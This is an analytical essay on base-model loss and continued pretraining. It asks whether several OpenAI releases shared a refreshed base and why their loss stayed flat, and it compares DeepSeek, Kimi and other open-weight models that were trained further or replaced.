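For almost three years after GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's base models barely fell, although the finished models became far more capable. During part of that time, several releases probably shared one base, which OpenAI had updated with newer text in mid-training. The company's figures could therefore show how further training affects an old base at the largest scale. But OpenAI has not published which models share a base, so outsiders have to infer it, mostly from each model's knowledge.

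### The published losses

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's base models in November 2026. He argues that most AI techniques only harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of text. If he is right, a base model's loss measures the main source of progress.

The test text is a fixed sample from OpenAI's own codebase. OpenAI had already evaluated GPT-4.5 on held-out internal code, according to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases. Models trained on the web often see public benchmark questions during training, so a high score can come from memory. OpenAI excludes the held-out code from its training data.

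The table shows the main values from Pachocki's post, as reported in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last two columns convert each loss into a perplexity and a typical probability for the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
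| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 2.0 | about 50% |

Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, is the exception in between, with a loss similar to that of GPT-5.5 more than a year later. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. GPT-6.2 has a far lower loss than GPT-5.2, and an unreleased internal model has a lower loss still.

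Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured this change by plotting the 13 published losses against release date and fitting two straight lines, excluding the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. With so few models, the ratio depends on how one fits the trend. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that METR puts it between about 4 and 10, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

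The slow first line overstates how much the loss fell after GPT-4. At 0.022 a year, the loss would fall by about 0.07 from late 2022 to early 2026, which is less than the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Raschka takes the same figures as confirmation that pretraining is not plateauing. They show that OpenAI's newest base models predict code much better than its old ones. Determining whether a single base can keep improving also requires knowing which of the models share one.

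### Which models seem to share a base

The best evidence that these models share a base comes from an outside test of how accurately each model recalls facts from different periods. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 do worse on late 2023 than on the periods just before and after it. People keep writing about events for years, so a collection of text that ends in late 2023 contains little about its last months. Further training on text from the first half of 2024 would add knowledge of 2024 but could leave a dip in late 2023. GPT-4o's original training text ended in the autumn of 2023, which is consistent with all four models sharing a base.

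Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI scaling, considers this strong support for a shared base. He also assigns the reasoning model o3 to the family, but only because he sees no other candidate for its base.

Nesov thinks GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 may share the same refresh. In that case, the three releases would differ only in their post-training, and would count as one repeat of mid-training rather than three.

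GPT-5.2 has no dip in late 2023, which suggests a new base whose original training text covered that period well. It is weak from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and it recalls that period much less well than the older family recalls the period covered by that family's refresh. The mid-training may have gone wrong, or the model may have learned the facts but fail to use them. For example, a model that answers as if it were still mid-2024 may describe someone who died in 2025 as alive, even if its training text reported the death. GPT-5.2 also recalls 2022 and 2023 less well than the other models do, so it may plausibly have a general problem with its answers.

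Press reports add some support. In December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI was developing a model called Garlic, using lessons from Shallotpeat, an earlier pretraining effort that had run into problems. One plausible reading is that Shallotpeat became GPT-5.2 and Garlic became GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. Rumours at the time identified Garlic as GPT-5.2, but Garlic was still in development on 2 December. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, which would have left very little time to finish and test Garlic.

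| Model | Likely base | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | One shared base, refreshed at least once after GPT-4o | Fairly strong |
| o3 | The same base as GPT-4o | Moderate, by elimination |
| GPT-5.2 | A new base | Probable |
| GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 | The base of GPT-5.2 with new mid-training, or a retrained version of it | Weak |
| GPT-5.5 | A new and probably larger base | Strong |

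Nesov's argument does not require the models to share weights. He is interested in how far reinforcement learning can take a model of a given design, and a base retrained from scratch with the same architecture and compute is about as good for that as the old one. But whether the models share weights is essential for studying repeated mid-training, because a retrained base has no earlier training that could help or harm it.

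### Did refreshing the old base keep the loss flat?

The inferred family suggests that OpenAI kept refreshing one base, that the refreshes stopped helping, and that the loss fell only with new pretraining. Part of this is very likely true. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plot models by release date, so every product built on an old base adds a later point at the old base's loss. GPT-5.1 came out about 18 months after GPT-4o, so reusing one base could by itself produce a long flat stretch.

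But the loss was already flat before this base existed and probably stayed flat after OpenAI replaced it. GPT-4o has a different tokenizer from GPT-4, so OpenAI almost certainly trained it from scratch, yet its loss is not much lower. GPT-5.2 probably has a new base too, and its loss is also close to GPT-4's. If both inferences are correct, OpenAI changed the base twice with little visible improvement in loss, so continued pretraining of an old base cannot be the only reason the loss stayed flat.

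The end of the flat stretch also casts doubt on the simple story that further training on an existing base had stopped working. The loss began to fall with GPT-5.3. If GPT-5.3 uses GPT-5.2's base with better mid-training, then the first improvement came from further training on an existing base. If Garlic was a new pretraining run, the improvement came from a new base. The evidence about GPT-5.3 is too weak to tell which is true, and the two possibilities have opposite implications for the value of mid-training.

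GPT-4.5 came out ten months before GPT-5.2 but had a lower loss, about the same as GPT-5.5's, so a lower loss was possible much earlier. OpenAI did not build its later flagship models on GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) lists it among the models that GPT-5 replaced in ChatGPT. A larger model is more expensive to run, and reinforcement learning adds to the expense because the model has to write a great many answers during training. The flat line therefore partly reflects OpenAI's choice of which base to develop further. It also fits the idea that model size limited the smaller bases, although GPT-4.5 may also have differed from them in its data and methods.

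The later GPT-4o models learned facts from 2024 during the refresh that GPT-4o's original training text could not have contained, even though their loss on a sample of OpenAI's code stayed flat. That sample is a poor test of this kind of learning, because knowing the news of 2024 hardly helps to predict the next token of a program.

Ordinary diminishing returns could also make a real gain too small to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base trained on 10 trillion tokens has a loss 0.4 above its floor and a scaling exponent of 0.1. Another 500 billion tokens of the same kind would lower the loss by only 0.002. Five such refreshes would lower it by less than 0.01 in total, almost invisible on a chart that runs from 0.99 to below 0.8. To see a clear drop, OpenAI would have needed a much longer refresh or data much closer to the test.

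Better-matched data can have a large effect on a specialised test, as code did on Python in the small models of Liu, Neubig and Xiong. If OpenAI's refresh had contained a lot of code of a kind new to the base, the loss on OpenAI's codebase would probably have changed. The loss stayed flat, so either the refresh consisted mainly of something else, or the base had already learned most of what it could from the added code, and only the second would be a sign of a plateau.

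### Changes in data, tokenizer and test text

A change in training data could have caused the later fall in loss as easily as the flat stretch. Toby Ord, a researcher who has criticised OpenAI's chart, points out that recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their loss on code could fall faster than their loss on other text. Raschka expects some future pretraining gains to come from choices such as how much code to include, which would directly affect this test.

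Patel and Han (2026) faced the same difficulty in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data varied, they considered loss on one fixed text an unfair comparison and used benchmark scores instead. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes had cut it 3.7-fold. Progress in data can therefore be large, but loss on code cannot measure how much of it is general. The experiments were tiny by OpenAI's standards, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models.

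Tests on open models weaken the objection about code. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The three losses correlated strongly, and his estimate of progress at a fixed loss hardly changed with the choice of text. But individual datasets sometimes agreed less closely, and Ivanov is unsure whether his main result applies to closed models such as OpenAI's. A correlation across models of very different sizes also cannot rule out that one company shifted its training data towards code in 2026.

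The change of tokenizer affects an earlier part of the chart. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used the cl100k tokenizer, and GPT-4o introduced o200k, whose vocabulary is about twice as large. A larger vocabulary usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict.

Suppose a passage of code has 300 tokens under the old tokenizer and 280 under the new one. A model with a loss of 0.91 per token has a total loss of 273 on the passage. An equally good model with the new tokenizer has the same total loss, but its loss per token is 0.975. It would look worse by 0.065, which is most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mowshowitz notes the concern that Pachocki's figures may not correct for this. If they don't, GPT-4o could be a better predictor than GPT-4 despite a similar published loss.

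This cannot explain the flat loss within the GPT-4o family, which presumably kept one tokenizer. It would explain the faster fall in 2026 only if OpenAI changed the tokenizer again, this time to one with shorter tokens.

The test set may also be too small. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out little code, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this. Every model is tested on the same text, so an unusually hard passage raises all the losses and largely cancels out in comparisons. Random error is therefore unlikely to produce a decline across several successive models. A more serious risk is that a small sample from one company's codebase covers a narrow range of programming styles, so a modest change in training data could have an outsized effect on the measured loss.

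### Failed runs and two years of research

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that does not depend on how OpenAI measured the loss. In this account, OpenAI spent about two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining. Then, around March 2026, a base model internally named Spud combined improvements from the whole period. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

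The steep fall after that could have come from larger runs. OpenAI had kept acquiring chips while its attempts to scale up were failing, so it had ample spare compute to train bigger models once it had solved the problems. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and the base of GPT-6.2, and that a company's largest training runs take three or four months. This leaves time for further scale-ups, especially if the runs overlapped. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation that alternatives need to improve on.

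Patel and Han's results suggest roughly how much two years of saved-up research might add. Gains of 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model recipes multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that pace, two years of progress would be equivalent to using about 3.5 times as much compute. Private research may have moved faster than the public methods they tested, and OpenAI's larger runs would have added to the jump.

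According to gw, OpenAI relied on the GPT-4o base because pretraining was not progressing, rather than the other way around. A company whose larger runs keep failing has good reason to refresh the base it already has. The flat loss would then reflect the lack of a good replacement, and would be weak evidence of how much more the old base could have learned.

However, the loss had already begun to fall with GPT-5.3, which probably came before Spud. If so, at least the first part of the improvement had another source, which could be either a new pretraining run or better mid-training.

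### GPT-4o and o3: equal losses, 22 points apart

The strongest evidence that loss leaves out an important part of capability comes from GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, both from the period of flat loss. Their losses are roughly equal, but GPT-4o scores 127 on capability and o3 scores 149, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

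Scores like these come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on a common scale. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply the score rises with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three from the results of many models on many benchmarks, so it can compare models tested on different sets of benchmarks. The expected score is 50% when C equals D, 73% when s·(C − D) is 1, and 88% when it is 2. Equal steps on the index therefore produce unequal steps in benchmark scores, and a point on the index has meaning only under this formula for scores.

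A gap of 22 points is still large on this index. Epoch AI estimates that the most capable models gain 16.6 points a year, as Ivanov notes, so the gap equals about 16 months of progress at the frontier.

Pachocki measures the base model's loss before reinforcement learning, so if o3 and GPT-4o share a base, their losses are equal almost by definition. The comparison shows how much post-training can add to an existing base. It does not show whether another round of mid-training would have helped, or whether o3's base had received one.

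According to OpenAI, GPT-5 outperformed o3 while using 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, and its answers were about 80% less likely to contain a factual error. If both models descend from GPT-4o's base, this improvement came from some combination of refreshed data and better post-training. OpenAI has not separated the effects of the two. Doing so would help show whether refreshing the data allows further gains from reinforcement learning, which tend to flatten on a single base.

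### Capability and loss sped up at different times

OpenAI's progress on the capability index accelerated in 2024, while its models' loss was flat. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in the middle or second half of that year, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's scores sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning caused both changes, and that Anthropic adopted it later.

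Epoch AI is more cautious about the cause, because several things changed in the same few months. Companies used more reinforcement learning and more compute to run their models, and the models began to write out long chains of reasoning. Three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined showed an acceleration, but the fourth, based on a set of programming tasks called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. One would expect this pattern if the acceleration came mostly from teaching models to use more time and tools, with little change in the base model.

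When OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither the ECI nor METR's capability index showed a matching acceleration. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers have proposed an explanation in a preliminary research note. They think models differ both in how well their base models predict text and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Benchmarks usually let models write at length, so the indices capture both abilities, while loss captures only text prediction. Pachocki points out that chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

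For example, suppose that in 2025 OpenAI's models gained 14 points on the index from better use of output tokens and 2 from better bases, and that in 2026 they gained 6 and 10. The index would rise by 16 points in both years, even though the bases improved five times as fast in 2026. A developer who watched only the index would not notice when the base reached a plateau or when the plateau ended.

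The lack of acceleration also fits Ord's criticism. If OpenAI's newer bases had mainly improved at predicting code like OpenAI's, the loss on that code would fall quickly while a broad index would barely change. The METR researchers present their explanation only as a possibility, and the published data cannot distinguish it from Ord's.

### Anthropic's curve and Kaplan's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in December 2026. Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster during 2026, though less clearly. OpenAI's acceleration looks so dramatic partly because its loss was so flat before that. The two companies used different test data, so their levels and slopes are not directly comparable. Still, if Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, OpenAI's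 flat stretch probably came from its own models and choices, not from a general limit on pretraining.

Anthropic's curve also has a flat part, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, where capability rose while loss stayed nearly constant. This resembles the pattern from GPT-4o to o3, on a smaller scale.

Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His main reservation is that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which gave Anthropic's models much of their capability. Large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains on the ECI with almost no change in loss. Pachocki had proposed that companies use loss to set common limits on how capable their models may become. Anthropic's concern, as Lorica summarises it, is that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

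Ivanov gives an extreme example of a mismatch between loss and capability. An extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z would give every token containing it a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite on any text that includes one. Real mismatches are less extreme but have the same cause, which is that loss counts every token in the test text, whether or not predicting it is useful.

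### Measurements that would settle the case

OpenAI could resolve much of the uncertainty by stating which models share weights and publishing the GPT-4o base's loss immediately before and after each refresh, measured on the same text with the same tokenizer. Reporting loss per byte instead of per token would also make GPT-4's loss comparable with that of its successors.

One test text would not be enough, because a refresh that teaches recent facts should lower the loss on recent news or reference articles even if it doesn't lower the loss on code. If the loss stopped falling on new text of the same kind as the refresh data, the case for a plateau would be much stronger. A separate test on older text would show whether the refresh had made the model forget anything.

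OpenAI would also need to say how many tokens each refresh used. A gain of 0.002 from 500 billion tokens could be ordinary diminishing returns, while the same gain from 10 trillion would suggest the base was close to its limit. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute for a similar reason. If GPT-4o reached GPT-4's loss with much less compute, the flat line between them would hide considerable progress in efficiency.

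The final learning-rate decay lowers the loss by itself, so a fair comparison of the old and refreshed bases would also give the old base the same decay on its old data.

OpenAI could measure the practical benefit of a refresh by post-training the bases from before and after it identically and comparing the resulting models on the ECI. If the model built on the refreshed base scored much higher even though the two bases had equal loss on code, the published curve would not show the refresh's main benefit.

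None of these figures would show whether the base's long earlier training had made it harder to improve. To test that, OpenAI would have to apply the same refresh, tuned separately, to an earlier checkpoint of the GPT-4o base.

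## Open-weight bases trained further: DeepSeek, Kimi and specialised models

Developers of open-weight models usually disclose which models share a base, so this takes less guesswork than it does for OpenAI's releases. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, each trained a large base further and then replaced it. Their reasons for replacing it are as informative about a possible plateau as the models' scores.

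### DeepSeek's V3 base and its replacement

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025). V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights, about 37 billion of which are used for each token. It was much stronger than V2, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes the improvement to architecture, model size, the number of training tokens and data quality together.

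DeepSeek then trained the V3 weights further, first for V3.1 and again for V3.2. The first step prepared the model for longer inputs, the kind of second stage that Qiao and colleagues studied. The second adapted it to a new attention method. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. DeepSeek's sparse attention uses a small component to score the earlier tokens with little computation, and attends only to those with the highest scores. The main purpose was to reduce the computation needed for long inputs, so V3.2 could succeed without scoring higher than V3.1, and equal scores would not be evidence of a plateau.

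For V4, DeepSeek trained two new base models from scratch, V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens and V4-Pro on 33 trillion (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The stated reason is that the computing resources needed for attention limited how long a model could reason and how large a task it could take on. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation as V3.2 for each new token and 10% as much memory for stored context. DeepSeek also changed the connections between layers and the optimizer. It did not give a lack of further improvement in the V3 weights as a reason for the redesign.

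The new bases did inherit V3's training data, which DeepSeek expanded with more long documents and more text in other languages. In September 2026 it introduced another base, V4.1-Flash, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text and images. The table combines DeepSeek's own test results for the four bases, as reported in *DeepSeek-V4* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). It leaves out the additional 196 billion weights that V4.1-Flash has in a separate lookup memory.

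| | V3.2 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| SimpleQA Verified (facts) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 62.8 | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 | 60.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.5 | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
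| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 45.2 |

V4-Flash and V4-Pro were trained on almost the same number of tokens, so comparing them comes close to testing the effect of size alone. V4-Pro, the larger model, correctly answered nearly twice as many factual questions on SimpleQA, but scored only slightly higher on GSM8K's school math word problems (92.6 compared with 90.8). A fixed size therefore seems to limit factual knowledge much more than simple arithmetic.

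Even so, V3.2 probably had enough weights to store more facts, since V4-Flash did about as well on tests of factual recall with less than half as many. V4-Flash scored slightly higher on SimpleQA and 33.9 to V3.2's 27.1 on FACTS Parametric, but half a point lower on TriviaQA. Its new architecture may explain part of the difference.

The old V3.2 base also kept the highest score on BigCodeBench, ahead of three successors each trained on at least twice as many tokens as V3 was originally. Based on this test alone, a developer would have had no reason to replace it.

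### Changes in DeepSeek's post-training

The finished models are harder to compare than the bases because DeepSeek also changed its post-training between V3.2 and V4. For V3.2, it used one stage of reinforcement learning that mixed several subjects. For V4, it trained separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and programming, then combined them by *on-policy distillation*, in which the new model writes its own answers and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the specialists'. If the finished V4 outperforms the finished V3.2, some of its lead may come from this change.

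For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek kept the same methods but changed the data. It built automated systems that produce tasks, working environments and checks on the answers, and it attributes essentially all of the post-training gains to them. It also prolonged reinforcement learning by merging the weights from several parallel runs and starting the next run from the merged model. Scores on programming tasks kept rising with more training, both within runs and from one run to the next. Because all these runs built on one base, they are direct evidence that a finished model can keep improving without more pretraining.

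V4.1-Flash's base also improved. On held-out code, internal documents and academic text, it was 5% to 10% better than V4-Pro with a third of the weights, and it had the lowest loss of the three newer bases on every set. DeepSeek attributes much of the progress to better data. Among other things, it removed poor machine translations and text written by weaker models, which it regards as hidden repetition that may do harm in a long training run. Ordinary deduplication could miss this repetition because the same content appears in new wording. A developer who trains an old base on a lot of such text could run into the limits of repeated data without noticing.

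### Kimi K2 trained for twice as long

Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 base, which has 1 trillion weights, on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). For K2.5, it took a checkpoint from near the end of that run and trained it on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images. According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot added new material to the text, gave more weight to code and limited how often any source could repeat. It then mid-trained the model on about 700 billion tokens, increasing the sequence length from about 33,000 tokens to 262,000.

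Moonshot's continued pretraining nearly doubled the base's total training, whereas most mid-training stages in earlier experiments added a few percent. Under the invented power law with an exponent of 0.1, even that increase would close only about 7% of the gap between the loss and its floor.

The table compares K2.5 with K2 Thinking, the earlier reasoning model built on K2. Scores are in percent, and the figures in brackets are average answer lengths in thousands of tokens.

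| Test | K2 Thinking | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 94.5 (30) | 96.1 (25) |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 89.4 (35) | 95.4 (27) |
| HMMT, November 2025 (mathematics) | 89.2 (32) | 91.1 (24) |
| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 78.6 (37) | 81.8 (36) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.6 (25) | 85.0 (18) |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.5 (13) | 87.6 (14) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 23.9 (29) | 31.5 (24) |

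K2.5 did better than the older model on all seven tests, averaging 81.2 compared with 77.5. It also wrote shorter answers on six of them, so the gain did not come from longer reasoning. The largest increase was on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions on which the older model had the most room to improve.

It is unclear how much of this came from the extra 15 trillion tokens, because Moonshot also changed the reinforcement learning. Moonshot found that reinforcement learning on problems with images raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, which has no images, by 2.1 points, from 84.3 to 86.4. The total difference between K2 Thinking and K2.5 on this test is 3.1 points. K2 Thinking also wrote some of the example answers used to fine-tune K2.5, so the newer model learned partly from the older one's post-training.

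Another experiment suggests that reusing a base trained only on text slightly lowers performance. Moonshot kept the total amounts of text and images fixed and introduced the images at the start of training, halfway through or after 80%. The average scores on text knowledge were 45.5, 43.9 and 43.1 respectively. K2's weights were first trained on images about halfway through their total training, so a model trained on both from the start might have done slightly better. The evidence is weak because introducing images later also required a larger share of images in each batch.

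### Why Moonshot built K3

In July 2026 Moonshot replaced K2 with K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and a new architecture. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot reasoned that open-weight developers had improved their post-training quickly while most of their bases stayed at around 1 trillion weights. It expected models built on bases of similar size to become more alike and fall further behind the best closed models. Moonshot's argument was therefore about the limits of a given model size, and the company did not say that K2's weights had become hard to train.

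K3 scored 93.5 on GPQA-Diamond and 43.5 on the full Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 87.6 and 30.1 for K2.5. The new architecture, data and training methods together made training about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, according to Kimi (2026). Such a gain can make a new base worthwhile even when further training is still improving the old one.

A rough calculation shows when. Let P be the compute already spent on the old base, C the compute available for the next round, and g the efficiency gain of the new recipe. Continuing with the old base gives the equivalent of P + C. Starting again gives g · C, which is larger when

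C > P / (g − 1)

With g = 2.5, training a new model from scratch is better if the developer can use more than two-thirds of the old base's original compute. K2.5's extra training used about as much compute as K2's original run, so with K3's recipe, using that compute to train a new model would have given a better result. A round of a few hundred billion tokens is far below the threshold, so continuing from the old base is better. The calculation assumes that earlier training counts in full towards the new goal, so any saturation would lower the threshold. But an old base can also use some of the new recipe's better data, which would raise the threshold.

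Recipes may be improving faster than this. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, reports a recipe more than 10 times as efficient as those of the leading open-weight bases. With g = 10, starting again becomes the better choice once the new compute reaches a ninth of the original.

### What the comparisons mix together

| Step | Original tokens | Tokens added to the old weights | Reported result |
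|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to V3.1 and V3.2 | 14.8 trillion | Stages for longer inputs and sparse attention | Longer and cheaper inputs |
| V3.2 to V4-Flash | 32 trillion | None (new base) | 2.8 points more on MMLU-Pro |
| V3.2 to V4-Pro | 33 trillion | None (new base) | 8.0 points more on MMLU-Pro |
| K2 to K2.5 | 15.5 trillion | About 15 trillion, then 0.7 trillion of mid-training | 3.7 points more on average over seven reasoning tests |

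None of these results isolates the value of continued pretraining. The V4 bases differ from V3.2 in size, architecture, data and number of tokens. K2.5 does continue K2's training, but its scores also reflect different post-training. Moonshot released K2.5 in its post-trained form, so outsiders cannot simply measure how much the additional tokens lowered the base model's loss.

Even with identical post-training for both bases, comparing K2 with K2.5 would not be enough to show a plateau, because many different curves fit two points. Showing one would require several checkpoints from within the added training.

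### SaulLM: legal training that stopped early

An older project came closer to holding the post-training constant. In *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024) adapted two open mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral-54B and Mixtral-141B, to law. They collected about 520 billion tokens of legal text, mostly from the web, and added general text as replay (about 2% of the mixture) and mathematics (5%).

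They then gave the smaller Mixtral model the same fine-tuning on examples and preferences, but without the legal pretraining. The version with legal pretraining did about 7% better on a set of legal reasoning tasks, with gains in all five task categories. Most of the legal text was public, so Mixtral had probably seen much of it already. The further training may therefore have helped partly by repeating familiar material, much as the first few repeats of a text do.

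The training loss of both models was still falling when the run ended, with no sign of levelling off. Colombo and colleagues concluded that longer training could help further, but they did not test whether the legal scores were still rising. The curve supports their conclusion only for loss on the training text, which can keep falling as a model memorises passages. A loss that is still falling after one stage is also consistent with diminishing returns.

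At the end of training, as the learning rate came down, good legal examples improved the model, whereas repetitive synthetic examples made it worse.

### Companies that train other developers' bases

*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes several companies that were adapting open bases in a similar way by 2026. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, first tried LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The models improved on the targeted tasks but got worse at others. The company then continued pretraining a base model from Qwen, the Chinese model family, on 200 billion tokens from a much larger collection of legal, regulatory, news and other text.

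The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, while the whole two-year effort cost about $40 million, including staff and infrastructure. Once a company has paid for the experts, data and tests, another round of training is cheap. Even a small gain could justify it, so continued updates don't necessarily mean that the gains remain large. The model from this effort handles 5% to 10% of the work inside the company's legal assistant, mainly reviewing large sets of documents, and commercial models handle much of the rest.

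Cursor's Composer 2 has a much longer training history. Cursor compared several open bases on their knowledge of code and on its own codebase, and chose Kimi K2.5. The weights had already been trained on about 31 trillion tokens, across K2's original pretraining and Moonshot's extension, before Cursor added its own code-heavy stage. Cursor evidently expected a base with this much training to keep learning. But Cursor also trained Composer in coding environments similar to its own product, so the finished model's quality does not show how much the added pretraining contributed.

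C3 AI, which sells business software, has repeated its customisation over five generations, moving to stronger open models as they appeared instead of repeatedly training the same weights. Its internal programming system does not appear in public text, and a model that could only look up the documentation passed 11% of the company's coding tests. C3 AI can reuse its own code, documentation and tests with each new model, so it can benefit from another developer's pretraining without paying for it. The improvement in its products over five generations therefore does not show whether the first base could have kept improving through five rounds of training.

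Other companies have more modest aims. Cisco continued training Llama 3.1 8B on billions of tokens of cybersecurity text, and ByteDance added a stage of e-commerce data to the training of its Valley3 model. The base models had probably been trained on little of this material, and a first round should help most in such cases.

### Ivanov's estimate at a fixed base loss

Since no model family isolates the effect of keeping the base the same, the nearest substitute is the statistical comparison by Ivanov, whose 19 models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion weights. His formula has this form:

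capability = a + b · (loss of the base) + c · (release date)

Capability is the ECI score, and he adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. The coefficient *c* is the gain of 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The formula explained 90% of the variation in the scores.

Over the same period, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year. 6.9 is 52% of that, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If two models have bases of equal loss, the formula predicts that one released 18 months after the other will score about 10 points higher.

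The two models will usually have different bases. Magic's measurements show how much bases with nearly equal loss can differ. The table gives the loss in bits per byte on text that Magic held out of its own training.

| Base | Private code | Research papers | Worked solutions in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.206 | 0.415 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |
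| Kimi K2 | 0.205 | 0.421 | 0.695 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.203 | 0.406 | 0.619 |

On code, the losses of all four are within about 2% of each other, although V4-Pro has more than five times as many weights as V4-Flash. On mathematics, Nemotron's loss is well below the others'. If a newer base has the same loss on code or web text as an older one but is better at mathematical reasoning, its finished model will probably score higher. Ivanov's formula would count that gain as an effect of the release date, even though it came from the base.

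The 6.9 points a year can therefore include better mid-training as well as better post-training, and longer answers may also contribute. Random error in the measured losses could also raise the estimate. Newer bases tend to have lower losses, so when loss is an imprecise measure of base quality, some of the effect of a better base appears as an effect of the date. When Ivanov restricted the data to a single developer, the result changed, but 52% stayed within the range of error.

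If the estimate also holds for closed models, a common limit on loss of the kind Pachocki proposed would at most halve the pace of progress. By the same estimate, a developer can keep improving a model on the same base for some time, but the model will fall behind. If it gained 6.9 points a year while the leading open-weight models gained 13.3, it would be about 13 points further behind after two years. Moonshot made a similar argument for building K3.

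The estimate may be too optimistic for a single base over a longer period. It comes from 18 months in which reasoning models were new and developers were rapidly finding better ways to train them. A straight line fits that period well, but gains from reinforcement learning on one base tend to level off, so the yearly gain could shrink once developers have used the easier improvements.
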